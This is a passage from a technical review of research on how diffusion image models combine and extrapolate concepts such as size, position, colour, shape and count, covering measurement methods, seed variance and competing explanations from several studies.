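Averaging makes the results easy to plot, but it loses information. An average probability of 0.6 for blue could mean that every circle is purplish and the probe gives each one a probability near 0.6. It could also mean that each model draws clearly blue circles 60% of the time and clearly red ones otherwise, or that three of the five models always succeed and the other two always fail. The last case is realistic, since Park and colleagues found that some runs reached almost 100% accuracy on the withheld class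 while others never did. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the experimenter also reports the results for each seed and shows some of the images.

### Did the probe see the withheld class?

It isn't clear whether Park and colleagues trained their probe on small blue circles, the class they withheld from the diffusion model. In their main description, they say they trained the probe on the diffusion model's training data, which would include only the other three classes. In the appendix, they say they sampled 4,096 images per class from the program. They trained the diffusion model on only 2,048 per class, so at least some of the probe's images must have been new, but "per class" could mean three classes or all four.

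For CelebA, the probe's training data probably included the withheld class. Park and colleagues sampled portraits from all four classes and tested the probe on 10% of the entire dataset.

Training the probe on the withheld class doesn't invalidate the test. The probe is applied only after the diffusion model has generated its images, so it can't give the diffusion model any information about that class.

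Hiding the class from the probe is riskier. Every small circle in the three trained classes is red, so the probe could learn to use small size as evidence of red and still label every image from those classes correctly. If the diffusion model then generated a small blue circle, the probe might label it red, and the experimenter would wrongly record a failure. The probe's error would come from the same correlation that the experiment tests the diffusion model on.

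Some of Park and colleagues' diffusion models reach almost 100% measured accuracy on small blue circles, so the probe can't always be misclassifying them. If it misclassifies only some, such as the less vivid ones, it could still make a diffusion model appear to learn later than it did.

Jeong and colleagues' design leaves less room for doubt. In the task with a coloured sphere and a coloured cube, their classifier chooses among all 100 pairs of colours, so it needs examples of every pair, including those missing from the diffusion model's training set. In general, researchers should probably train the classifier on the same number of examples of each combination and report its accuracy separately for the combinations withheld from the generative model.

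### Measuring concepts with fixed rules

Simple images don't need a trained classifier. In their VGL experiments, Sethi and colleagues use a fixed computation for each concept.

| Concept | Computation | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Size | area A of the object, converted to a radius by √(A/π) | overlap of at least 0.90 with a circle of the requested size |
| Position | centroid of the object's pixels | within 2 pixels |
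| Rotation | best match among drawings of the arrow at every whole degree | within 5 degrees |
| Count | number of separate regions larger than 30 pixels | exact match |
| Shape | best match among templates of the shapes | exact match |
| Colour | average colour of the object, matched to the nearest colour in the palette | exact match |

Every computation except the one for rotation starts by separating the object from the background. For a single circle, Sethi and colleagues convert the image to greyscale and use Otsu's method, which picks the brightness level that best divides the pixels into two groups. They treat the group along the edge of the image as background, then fill small holes and remove stray specks. This produces a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object, and they calculate the radius from its area.

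The object count is 0 if the two groups of pixels differ by less than 20 grey levels, because a blank image has no natural division into two groups. An object must cover at least 30 pixels to be counted. This excludes specks but keeps real circles, which cover about 61 pixels. If two objects touch, a further step tries to separate them.

The conditions for a pass are choices, and it is worth working out what they allow. For size, the overlap is the area that the two circles share, divided by the total area that they cover. If both have the same centre, the smaller circle lies inside the larger one, so the overlap is just the ratio of their areas. For a requested radius of 10:

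radius 10.5: 10² / 10.5² = 100 / 110.25 ≈ 0.907, which passes

radius 10.6: 10² / 10.6² = 100 / 112.36 ≈ 0.890, which fails

Any radius from about 9.49 to 10.54 passes, so the tolerance is roughly 5% in either direction. In pixels, the test is much stricter for small circles. A radius of 30 can be off by 1.5 pixels and still pass, but a circle of radius 2 covers only about 13 pixels, so two extra pixels are enough to fail it.

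Overlap also depends on position. Suppose the comparison circle has a radius of 10 pixels and is at the centre of the image, and the model draws a circle of the same size one pixel to the side. The overlap is about 0.88, so the circle fails the size test even though only its position is wrong. For models that take several concepts at once, Sethi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the areas of the two objects.

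The colour rule always assigns a label from the palette, however odd the colour is. Red in this palette is (255, 0, 0) and orange is (255, 128, 0), so the label for a colour between the two changes from red to orange when its green component passes 64. Sethi and colleagues also run some experiments with 16 colours instead of eight. The larger palette leaves less space around each colour, so a small error that is harmless with eight colours can count as a failure with 16.

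### Choosing between probes and rules

The main advantage of a rule is that it has no training set. It can't learn that small circles are usually red, so there is little reason to expect it to work worse on withheld combinations. Anyone can also read the rule and work out what it will do, as in the example of the 10.6-pixel circle.

Rules, however, work only on the kinds of image they were designed for. Otsu's method fails on textured backgrounds, so Sethi and colleagues separated objects by colour saturation instead when they tested textured images. Nobody has a simple formula for deciding whether a face is smiling, so a probe is often the only practical option for photographs.

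Both probes and rules can mislabel malformed outputs. A probe that chooses between red and blue has no "neither" option, so it labels a green circle as some mixture of the two. Rules can have the same weakness. When Sethi and colleagues asked one model for arrows close to 0 degrees, it drew X-shaped blobs, and template matching still assigned them angles such as 210 degrees. Those angles were far enough from the request to count as failures, but the rule would have passed a blob that happened to match best near the requested angle.

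It helps if a classifier's labels cover the mistakes a generator is likely to make. Jeong and colleagues never ask for more than ten spheres, but their count classifier can output any number up to 20 because the diffusion models often draw too many. A classifier limited to ten would have to undercount a scene of 12 spheres, and if it output "ten" when ten had been requested, the experimenter would wrongly record a success.

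### How measurement errors change a score

Suppose a model succeeds on a fraction p of its outputs, and a probe is right with probability a, whether the output is a success or a failure. The measured success rate is then

a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − p)

The first term counts the successes that the probe recognises and the second counts the failures that it mistakes for successes. With a probe that is right 95% of the time and a true success rate of 10%, this gives

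0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

If labels are wrong for 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a true success rate of 10% is measured as 14%, and almost a third of the apparent successes are false. A model that never succeeds would still score 5%, while a true rate of 90% is measured as 86%. The errors pull scores towards 50%, so they inflate scores most when the model almost always fails, as it often does on withheld combinations.

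The probe's errors affect comparisons between models less. With this probe, a measured difference is 90% of the true difference, so a model that improves still appears to improve. But a score of 5% is not evidence that the model has ever succeeded.

In principle, the experimenter can correct the score by solving the formula for p. In the example above, (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90 recovers the true rate of 10%. This works only if the probe is as accurate on generated images as on the images used to check it, and equally accurate on successes and failures. The second assumption is doubtful for a probe trained without the withheld class, because the true successes all belong to that class.

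### Checking the measurements

Experimenters can check a measurement by running it on images whose concept values they already know. Sethi and colleagues ran their rules on images from their own program, including the withheld values and combinations. Every image passed in the main experiments. In additional experiments on size and count, including those with textured images, at least 99% of images passed in every group.

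Jeong and colleagues used diffusion models that produce a compressed code, which a separate network, an autoencoder, turns into an image. If the autoencoder blurred the spheres together, a correct code could lead to an image with the wrong count. To test for this, they passed between 5,000 and 20,000 correctly labelled scenes through the autoencoder and ran the classifiers on the resulting images.

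| Task | Accuracy on the main concept | Accuracy of the separate colour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spheres | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| Sphere and cube colours | 99.98% | not needed |
| Direction between spheres | 100% | 99.96% |

These scores are close to perfect, partly because Jeong and colleagues also trained the classifiers on autoencoder reconstructions. The scores are good evidence that the autoencoder doesn't cause the diffusion models' mistakes.

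On CelebA, Park and colleagues' probe classified one attribute correctly about 95% of the time and the other 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both attributes right on about 92% of portraits. This accuracy is enough to show a large shift in what a model generates, but small differences in the scores could easily come from the probe's errors. Park and colleagues also looked at the generated portraits, which matched the probe's outputs well enough that they don't think a poorly calibrated classifier explains their findings.

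All of these accuracy figures come from well-formed images. The program draws proper circles, the autoencoder starts from proper scenes, and the CelebA test set contains real photographs. Generated images can contain half-merged spheres and other malformed shapes, and a measurement that is perfect on well-formed images can be unreliable on these. It would help if researchers labelled a few hundred generated images by hand, including some malformed ones, and reported how often the measurement agrees with their labels. This concern is greater with pretrained models, whose outputs researchers often judge with object detectors and question-answering models.

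### When objects touch

Sethi and colleagues' experiment with shape and count shows that a rule can pass every ground-truth check and still give a misleading score. Each training image contains one, two or three objects of the same shape in a row. The objects are 10 pixels wide and their centres are 12.5 pixels apart, so the gap between neighbours is only 2.5 pixels.

The shape rule treats each connected region of pixels as one object, and an image passes only if every region has the requested shape. If a model is asked for two triangles and draws both well but slightly too close together, they form a single region that doesn't look like a triangle, and the image fails on shape.

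With 75% coverage, 79% of the images for withheld combinations contained touching objects that merged into one region and matched no shape. The models scored 10.0% on shape and 46.4% on count.

The count rule does better because it can split merged objects by cutting a region where it becomes much narrower. This works when two circles touch, because the region is narrow at the point of contact. But two squares joined along a full side form a rectangle, which has no narrow point, so the rule would count them as one object. The accuracy of the count can therefore depend on shape, even though the experiment is supposed to measure count and shape separately.

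Objects in the training images never touch, so generating touching objects is a real mistake, but it is a mistake about spacing. The shape score of 10.0% may be much lower than the share of images in which a person would recognise the correct shape. The experimenter could check this by splitting the merged regions, classifying each piece, and reporting touching objects as a separate kind of error.

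The ground-truth check couldn't have revealed this problem, because the program always leaves a gap. For the same reason, it is worth looking at some of the failures before accepting a very low score.

### What incomplete labels do to the model

The labels also condition the model during training, so gaps in them can affect what it learns. Park and colleagues tested this using 1,000 images per class, training on red circles, blue circles and red triangles and withholding blue triangles.

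They then picked some of the red triangle images at random and masked the word "red" in their prompts, leaving only "triangle". The images stayed the same. After training, they gave the model the complete prompt "blue triangle" and looked at the images it generated.

With no masking, the model drew blue triangles. As Park and colleagues masked a larger share of the red-triangle prompts, the triangles turned purple, and when they masked all of these prompts, the triangles came out red. Masking also increased the number of training steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on the withheld class.

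This probably happens because the prompts no longer separate the two concepts. When every prompt is complete, "red" predicts the object's colour and "triangle" predicts its outline. When "red" is missing, only "triangle" can predict the colour, and every triangle in the training set is red. The model therefore learns to associate "triangle" with red, and this association interferes with the effect of "blue" when a prompt contains both words.

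Park and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. If blue is 1, red is 0 and α is the percentage of masked prompts, the model's colour for a requested blue triangle heads towards

1 − s · α

They set s to 0.01, so the target is 1 with no masking, 0.5 with half the prompts masked and 0 with all of them masked. This matches the change from blue through purple to red. But they assumed the relationship was linear, so the formula describes the pattern without explaining it. A stronger colour input can still produce blue triangles with half the prompts masked, so the target isn't a hard limit on what the model can do.

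Removing labels isn't always harmful. For classifier-free guidance, Park and colleagues blanked 20% of the conditions during training, removing each condition entirely and choosing them at random across all classes. In contrast, masking "red" only on triangles removes one concept's label from one class, which leads the model to associate triangles with red.

Captions on real images often have this kind of gap. People rarely write that a strawberry is red, because it is usually obvious. Park and colleagues show that PixArt-α, a pretrained text-to-image model, draws a red strawberry when the prompt asks for a yellow one. The cause could be missing colour words in the captions or a lack of yellow strawberries in the training images. Park and colleagues varied one and held the other fixed for the triangles, but nobody did this for PixArt-α.

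## Reading scores on unseen values and combinations

A score on withheld data is hard to interpret by itself. In VGL, a model that never draws a new angle can still pass 11% of the tests on angles outside its trained range. A model can also fail on new values because it hasn't finished learning the values it was trained on. Two checks deal with these problems and should come before any comparison of scores.

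### Trained values and the nearest-value baseline

The first check is accuracy on the training conditions. Sethi and colleagues trained models on images of two to seven circles. After the usual 1,000 passes through the data, the models drew the right number only 69.7% of the time, so a failure to draw eight circles at that point would have been weak evidence that they couldn't extrapolate. Accuracy on the trained counts reached 100% after 3,000 passes, and the main results come from these longer runs.

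Some of the additional counting experiments don't meet this standard. With larger circles at random positions and ordinary training, the models got 54.7% of the trained counts right. Their accuracy on new counts was between 13% and 18%, but because they hadn't learned the trained counts, these figures can't show how well a model extrapolates after learning them.

The second check compares the model with a simple rule that always returns the nearest trained value. For size, it draws a circle of radius 20 for every request above the trained range:

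requested radius 21: 20² / 21² = 400 / 441 ≈ 0.907, which passes

requested radius 22: 20² / 22² = 400 / 484 ≈ 0.826, which fails

The rule also fails on every larger radius and on the four small ones, so it passes one test in 14, or 7.1%. For rotation, the trained range ends at 45° and 315° and the tolerance is 5°, so the rule passes from 40° to 44° and from 316° to 320°. These are 10 of the 89 test angles, or 11.2%. The rule scores 0% on position and count because every test value lies outside the tolerance.

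The same copying rule scores about 70% on radii halfway between trained ones, and 100% on positions and angles halfway between trained ones. A model's score of 97% is therefore better than copying for in-between radii, but slightly worse for in-between positions.

To tell whether a model follows the rule, the experimenter has to look at the values it produces, because a model could match the rule's score in another way. In a two-concept experiment with position and rotation, Sethi and colleagues' models scored 0.0% on new angles, and the images showed nearly every arrow at the nearest trained angle. Those images are much better evidence of copying than the score alone.

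### How far the models extrapolate

For the main single-concept experiments, Sethi and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer with about 22 million parameters on 10,000 images. They then generated 20 images for each requested value. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across training runs that differ only in their random seed.

| Concept | Trained values | Values in between | Values outside the range | Nearest-value rule outside the range | Runs |
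|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100% | 96.8% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 7.5 | 7.1% | 3 |
| Position | 100% | 97.4% ± 3.2 | 29.7% ± 16.8 | 0% | 3 |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 68.0% ± 28.9 | 11.2% | 10 |
| Count | 100% | not tested | 52.5% ± 34.5 | 0% | 3 |

On average, the models beat the nearest-value rule outside the range on all four concepts, so they do extrapolate to some extent.

The 51.5% for size is an average over new radii with very different pass rates. In all three runs, most circles passed at every radius from 21 to 24, and most failed from 27 upwards. Among the smaller circles, most passed at radius 3 and all failed at radius 1. The average therefore depends heavily on where the experimenter stops testing. When Sethi and colleagues stopped at radius 25 instead of 30, the same design scored 77.6%.

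The limit seems to depend on the trained range, not on particular sizes. In single runs, a model trained on radii 9 to 16 succeeded on radii 5 to 18, and one trained on radii 11 to 26 succeeded on radii from 7 to at least 32.

A failed output can still show some extrapolation. At every radius outside the trained range except 1, the models came closer to the requested size on average than the nearest-value rule did, even where they failed. The largest circles became squarish. Circles at distant positions landed too far inward, though usually just outside the trained square. A pass rate counts these outputs as failures, just like exact copies of the nearest trained value, so it helps to report the measured size or position as well.

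Size extrapolates better than rotation or position when tests are at similar distances from the trained range. At distances between 7% and 14% of the range's width, size scored 100% in every run, while rotation averaged 51.5% and position 48.8%. Rotation has the highest average in the table, but its tests are closer to the trained range.

The count score is based on only four test values (0, 1, 8 and 9), so each is worth 25 percentage points. One of the three runs passed only at 0, where it left the image blank. A blank image is correct for 0, but a model that drew nothing for any unfamiliar low number would also pass. Success at 9 is better evidence that a model has learned to count.

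### What a single training run can show

Sethi and colleagues trained the rotation model ten times on the same images, changing only the random seed. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the trained angles and on the angles between them. Their average errors on trained angles were nearly the same, from 0.24 to 0.37 degrees. Outside the trained range, accuracy varied across runs from 32.3% to 100%.

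| Runs | Average error outside the range | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Four | below 2° | 99.9% to 100% |
| Three | 8° to 15° | 32.3% to 63.2% |
| Three | 43° to 59° | 36.6% to 53.3% |

The 68.0% average is not typical of any run, because no run scored between 63.2% and 99.9%. Accuracy also does not distinguish the two weaker groups. Their averages are almost the same, although models in the middle group miss by moderate amounts and models in the last group draw X-shaped blobs near 0°.

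A single run with 100% accuracy shows that this architecture can extrapolate across the whole set of test angles after training on these data, but not that the next run will. A single failed run shows even less, since four of the other nine runs might succeed.

Three runs are better, but still not many. If someone had picked three of these ten runs at random, the chance of getting none of the four successful ones would have been

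(6/10) × (5/9) × (4/8) = 1/6

One in six such experiments would have suggested that the model never extrapolates fully. The rate of collapse is also uncertain, since three of ten runs collapsed near 0°, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60% for the underlying rate.

This spread limits what one can conclude from comparing designs. A single run trained on a wider range, from 30° to 329°, scored 100% on the remaining angles, which are all within 30° of that range. At the same distances from their own training range, the original ten runs scored between 47.9% and 100%, so the wider range may have made no difference. The single run with training angles 30° apart can still be informative, because it scored well below the worst of the ten.

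### Conditioning, architecture and size

The largest effects in VGL come from how the model receives the number. The default method multiplies the number by learned weights and passes the result through a small network. Sethi and colleagues also tried a sinusoidal method, which turns the number into sines and cosines at many frequencies. The sinusoidal method cut accuracy outside the range from 51.5% to 7.1% for size and from 68.0% to 26.6% for rotation. The nearest-value rule also scores 7.1% for size.

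A likely reason is that the default method keeps the radii in order. Its internal code for radius 25 continues roughly in the direction that the codes for the trained radii follow, whereas the sinusoidal code follows a long, winding path. Sethi and colleagues suggest this explanation and illustrate it with plots of the codes.

Accuracy outside the range was even lower when CLIP's encoding of a sentence replaced the number, at 0.0% for size and 8.4% for rotation. Both scores are below those of the nearest-value rule. Each figure comes from one run, but the drop in size accuracy is far larger than the spread between the default runs.

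Other choices help some concepts and hurt others. The table gives average accuracy outside the trained range.

| Design | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Condition adjusts the network's activations | 31.0% | 61.5% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Diffusion on a compressed code instead of pixels | 7.1% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| About 306 million parameters instead of 22 million | 44.5% | 42.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |

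The default design adds the condition as extra items in the sequence that the transformer processes. Using the condition to adjust the network's activations instead raised the average scores for position and count but lowered them for size and rotation. A U-Net, an older convolutional architecture, scored 79.6% on count but only 11.2% on rotation, which was no better than the nearest-value rule.

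Many of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs. For example, the larger transformer's six-point drop on rotation means very little when the default runs differ by almost 68 points. The results do show that a model with 14 times as many parameters does not extrapolate well on everything.

The compressed codes may have scored poorly partly because the transformer divided them into only 16 pieces, compared with 1,024 for the pixel version. Dividing the code into 64 pieces raised the size score to 36.1%, but the rotation score stayed at 18.5%.

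More training images didn't help either. Sethi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images and kept the number of training steps almost constant. On the narrower set of tests, size accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% and position accuracy between 68% and 74%. The added images showed only values already in the smaller set, so this experiment doesn't test whether a wider variety of values would help.

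In VGL, the design that interpolates best can't be assumed to extrapolate best. Across the designs, accuracy on in-between values was only weakly correlated with accuracy outside the range for size and position (at most 0.30 in absolute value).

### More combinations or more images of each?

For pairs of concepts, Sethi and colleagues asked whether it is better to train on more combinations or on more images of each one. When the total number of training images was fixed, models trained on more of the 32 combinations of colour and shape got more of the withheld combinations right, for every total tested. Adding images without adding combinations did not consistently improve results.

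The effect outweighs a large difference in images per combination. With 24 combinations and 5,000 images, the model trains on about 208 images of each combination. With 8 combinations and 15,000 images, it trains on 1,875 of each, nine times as many, and still does worse.

They then varied the numbers of shapes and colours while keeping the total near 15,000 images. An image counts as correct only if both its shape and colour are right. The fourth column is the number of combinations divided by the number of colours.

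| Shapes and colours | Training combinations | Colours per shape | Shapes per colour | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 38.4% ± 38.4 |
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 42.0% ± 25.2 |
| 4 and 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 59.1% ± 1.9 |
| 4 and 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 89.6% ± 18.0 |
| 8 and 16 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 100% (one run) |
| 8 and 8 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 100% ± 0.0 |
| Six other designs | 24 to 96 | 6 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 100% |

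Accuracy is near 40% when each shape appears in two colours on average, and 100% in every design with six or more. Four of the designs with six or more have only one run each, but the two with exactly six have three runs each.

The number of shapes per colour probably matters too. Every colour has to appear in training, so with 8 combinations and eight colours, each colour appears with exactly one shape. The training images then fit the rule "colour determines shape" perfectly. The same happens with 16 combinations and 16 colours. That design scores 59.1%, while the other three designs with four colours per shape, in which each colour has two or more shapes, score between 89.6% and 100%. Twelve designs are too few to separate these effects, and Sethi and colleagues found that the total number of combinations predicts accuracy almost as well as the number per shape.

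The figure of six is not a general rule, because other pairs of concepts behave differently. This table shows accuracy on one concept when the model draws a withheld combination.

| Concept measured | Other concept | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Shape | Position | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Rotation | Position | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
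| Size | Position | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Count | Colour | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Size | Shape | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |

At a nominal 25% coverage, shape accuracy is 93.2% in one pair and 12.9% in another, so no single number can summarise how well these models generalise shape. The numbers of images and training steps also increase with coverage in this table, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of coverage than the experiments with fixed totals.

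Separate accuracies also don't determine how often the whole image is right. At 75% coverage, the models got the size right in 72.3% of images and the shape right in 93.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be right in 0.723 × 0.937, or about 68%, of images. But 22% of images had only the size wrong and 6% had both wrong, so about 72% were fully correct. Most of the size errors came from triangles of radius 12, which the models drew about 8% too large.

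### The decline in MOSAIC

Jeong and colleagues found a similar effect of coverage in scenes with several objects. As they withheld more diagonals of the ten-by-ten grid, accuracy on the withheld pairs fell in all three tasks, with training sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 images. It fell least for pairing the colours of a sphere and a cube, more for counting, and most for placing one sphere in a given direction from another.

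Accuracy on trained pairs stayed high for colours and directions, so poor learning of the trained directions doesn't explain the failures on withheld ones. For counting, it was lower and less stable, and it rose with more data. Some of the failures on withheld counts may reflect incomplete learning of counting itself.

More data also raised accuracy on withheld pairs in MOSAIC, but VGL found no such gain for colour and shape. The two results are compatible, since VGL's models may have had little left to learn from its simple images after 5,000 examples, while MOSAIC's were still improving on trained counts. Even with 100,000 images, though, accuracy fell as more pairs were withheld. Longer training didn't help, as accuracy on the withheld pairs levelled off.

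Jeong and colleagues also looked at which mistakes the models made with half the pairs withheld. Wrong colours were usually similar to the correct one, such as red or blue in place of purple. Wrong counts were typically off by one. Wrong directions showed no clear pattern. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the models had at least partly learned colour and number, but hadn't learned direction as a separate concept.

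A version of the nearest-value rule supports their reading of the counts. Suppose a model always drew the closest number of spheres that it had seen in the requested colour. With five diagonals withheld, it would be off by one on 18 of the 50 missing pairs and by two or more on the other 32. The models did better than this, since their errors were mostly off by one, so they must have carried over something about number from other colours.

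When only the first diagonal is withheld in the colour task, the withheld pairs are the ten in which the sphere and the cube have the same colour. The training images then fit the rule "the two objects never match", but every test requires a matching pair. A model could therefore fail because it learned that rule rather than because of a general inability to combine colours. Withholding a different diagonal first would distinguish these explanations.

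Jeong and colleagues checked whether their results depended on details of the model. A U-Net and a model that received CLIP encodings of sentences both showed the same decline, although the second did somewhat better on withheld pairs. In another version, the model had to draw two objects from ten categories, such as a dog and a bicycle, from varied viewpoints, with one object sometimes partly hiding the other. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell quickly again, and the models often drew only one object.

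### Where VGL and MOSAIC can be compared

Both sets of experiments show that a model can learn every trained combination and still fail on new ones, and that it usually does better on new ones when it has trained on more combinations. Colour is among the easiest concepts to combine in both sets. This agreement is useful evidence because the experimental designs are so different.

| | VGL, pairs of concepts | MOSAIC |
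|---|---|---|
| Objects in an image | usually one, at most four | two, or one to ten when counting |
| Numbers in the condition | numerical values | unordered categories |
| Diffusion operates on | pixels | a compressed code |
| Withheld pairs | random | neighbouring diagonals |
| Score | usually each concept separately | both concepts correct |
| Model tested | after a fixed amount of training | the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy |

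The same differences make it impossible to compare the percentages directly. The choice of checkpoint matters especially for counting, because accuracy can peak early in training and then fall.

VGL and MOSAIC test different spatial skills, so their results don't contradict each other. VGL's models receive the coordinates of a single object, and they placed objects correctly in at least 95% of images for nearly all withheld combinations at 50% coverage or more. In MOSAIC, where direction was the hardest task, the model receives the code for a direction and has to place one sphere relative to another whose position the condition doesn't give. Success at placing an object at given coordinates is no evidence of success at placing one object relative to another.

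The sentence experiments don't conflict either. CLIP encodings of sentences ruined interpolation and extrapolation in VGL but slightly improved composition in MOSAIC. In VGL, the encoding replaced a number that preserved the order of the values, while in MOSAIC it replaced a list of zeros with a single one, which didn't encode any order.

Finally, MOSAIC doesn't test values outside the trained range, so only VGL has evidence on extrapolation.

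### When one concept is out of range

If a model has learned concepts separately, an unusual value for one shouldn't make the others less accurate. Sethi and colleagues tested this by requesting a value outside the trained range for one concept and scoring the concepts that stayed within their trained ranges. All the figures below come from models with 75% coverage.

| Concept out of range | Concept in range | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
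|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Size | 99.7% | 8.9% |
| Position | Rotation | 100.0% | 54.4% |
| Position | Shape | 100.0% | 33.0% |
| Position | Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Size | Position | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Rotation | Position | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Only an out-of-range position substantially lowered the scores for other attributes. An out-of-range size did not affect position or shape, and an out-of-range count did not affect colour. A model trained on size, position, shape and colour together showed the same pattern. When position was out of range, shape fell to 32.0% and size to 79.5%, but colour stayed at 100%.

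The scores fall by different amounts in different runs, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its strength. In two runs of a three-concept model, an out-of-range position lowered the shape score to 20.4% in one and 59.9% in the other, and the size score to 30.9% and 84.7%.

At 25% coverage, size accuracy was 46.3% with position inside the range and 49.5% with position outside it. The lack of a drop isn't good evidence that the concepts had become independent, because the model was already failing on more than half of the withheld combinations inside the range.

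Sethi and colleagues didn't test why position has this effect. A plausible explanation is that position determines which part of the image the model must draw in. In the experiment with position and shape, every object extends 10 pixels to each side of its centre. The training objects are centred up to 7 pixels right of the middle of the image, so they reach at most 17 pixels from the middle on that side. The test objects are centred 14 pixels to the right, so they reach 24 pixels. About a third of each test object's width therefore lies where every training image had only background.

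A model may draw a broken or distorted object when the position is out of range. That would lower the scores for size, shape and rotation, which all depend on the outline, but even a fragment can have the right colour. The images fit this explanation, as 65% of the four-concept model's samples with only position out of range contained a malformed object that matched no shape.

The size experiment could test the idea further. A circle of radius 6 at the new position reaches 20 pixels to the right, while the largest trained circles already reach 21. If unfamiliar pixels are the problem, the smallest circles should keep their size better than the largest ones. If they fail just as often, the more likely cause is that the unfamiliar position value disrupts the network's other computations.

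### Does a continuous training objective explain success?

One proposed explanation for why models succeed or fail is what they learn to predict. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares four types of model on withheld combinations of concepts. The most important contrast is between a diffusion transformer, which predicts continuous values, and MaskGIT, which represents an image as entries from a fixed codebook and learns to fill in missing entries. MaskGIT's training loss treats the entries as separate categories, so it doesn't account for how close a wrong entry is to the right one.

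In one experiment on CelebA, a diffusion transformer and MaskGIT were trained on four combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling. When tested on an unseen combination, a non-smiling man with blond hair, the diffusion transformer could generate the image, while MaskGIT produced a badly distorted face.

These two models differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues varied one difference at a time, mainly using simple images with three concepts, each with two possible values. They trained their probes on every combination, including the withheld ones.

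1. They gave the diffusion transformer a codebook-based image encoder like MaskGIT's. It still combined concepts successfully.
2. They tested MAR, which fills in missing parts of an image like MaskGIT but uses a diffusion loss. It also succeeded.
3. They tested GIVT, which fills in missing parts and predicts continuous values without a diffusion loss. It did far better than MaskGIT, and switching from GIVT to MAR brought a smaller gain.

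This leaves the continuous output and its matching loss as the main difference. Farid and colleagues couldn't separate those two because each loss works only with its own kind of output. They also added a second loss to MaskGIT that made it predict continuous internal values, and this partly restored its ability to combine concepts. They say they can only speculate about why.

The experiments are well designed, but they can't explain the failures in VGL and MOSAIC, because the models there already have continuous objectives. Under the same kind of objective, accuracy is 38.4% with 8 combinations of colour and shape and 100% with 24. A continuous objective may help a model combine concepts, but it isn't enough on its own.

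Farid and colleagues also found that the diffusion transformer became less reliable on unseen combinations when they replaced exact values in the condition with two-way categories. When they removed each concept's value from 10% of the conditions at random, several unseen combinations failed. The cause may be the same as with Park and colleagues' masked prompts, where a missing colour word led the model to associate triangles with red.

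This finding is more consistent with VGL's poor extrapolation with sentences than with the composition results. Colour and shape are categories in VGL, yet the models combined them perfectly after training on enough pairs.

### Does local denoising explain it?

Bradley proposes a different explanation, based on which parts of the image and the condition affect each pixel. Suppose a condition lists the locations of several objects, c₁ to c_K, and each location controls a separate set of pixels, M₁ to M_K. If the objects don't otherwise affect each other, the probability of an image is a product:

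p(x | c₁, …, c_K) = p(x_rest | no condition) · p(x_M₁ | c₁) · … · p(x_M_K | c_K)

Here x_rest is the background. Bradley proves that a distribution has this form exactly when the ideal denoising step at each pixel is local. For a pixel in M₁, this step depends only on the other pixels in M₁ and on c₁.

This would make it easy to draw more objects than any training image contains. The area around each object would resemble areas in the training images, and adding a seventh object elsewhere would not change that. But the training loss does not force the network to work this way.

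Bradley tested the idea on scenes of simple solids, using several kinds of condition. The table shows the number of objects up to which each model succeeded at least sometimes, as judged by a classifier. This is a lenient standard, so a high number doesn't mean that a model was reliable.

| Condition during training | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
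| Grid that marks every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid that marks one random object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid that marks one random object, with a local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The grid and the list give the same locations, but only the grid let a model trained on up to three objects draw more than three. During the noisy stages of generation, when the layout takes shape, each part of the image in that model responded mainly to nearby marks. The other two models lacked this pattern.

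A correlation like this could have another cause, so the most persuasive evidence is the last row, where Bradley changed a failing network to make it local. The training images and condition stayed the same, and the limit rose from two objects to nine. A local network with the list of coordinates also reached nine.

It is less clear how far this explains the results in VGL and MOSAIC. In VGL, colour and shape affect the same pixels, so the formula can't apply to them directly, yet the models combined them perfectly at high coverage. Extrapolating size involves only one condition, so there is nothing to separate.

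MOSAIC's order of difficulty fits the idea better, because a sphere's colour affects only that sphere, the number of spheres is a property of the whole image, and a direction links two objects that may be far apart. However, nobody has measured whether MOSAIC's models denoise locally. Jeong and colleagues tried confining objects to fixed regions of the image, which should make a local solution easier to learn. On withheld pairs, counts and directions became somewhat more accurate but colours became less accurate, so the share of fully correct images hardly changed. Jeong and colleagues also object that Bradley's models receive each object's location, which users of ordinary image generators rarely provide.

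Bradley extends the theory to concepts that overlap in the image by looking for the same separation in the network's internal features. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, concepts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, changed these features less similarly than concepts from the same category. The average similarities were 0.27 to 0.33 between categories and 0.41 to 0.47 within them. The theory requires different concepts to have a similarity near zero, and even that wouldn't prove that the network treats them separately. Bradley calls these results only suggestive. An intervention on internal features, like the one that raised the limit from two objects to nine, would be a much stronger test.

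## Following training as a path through concept space

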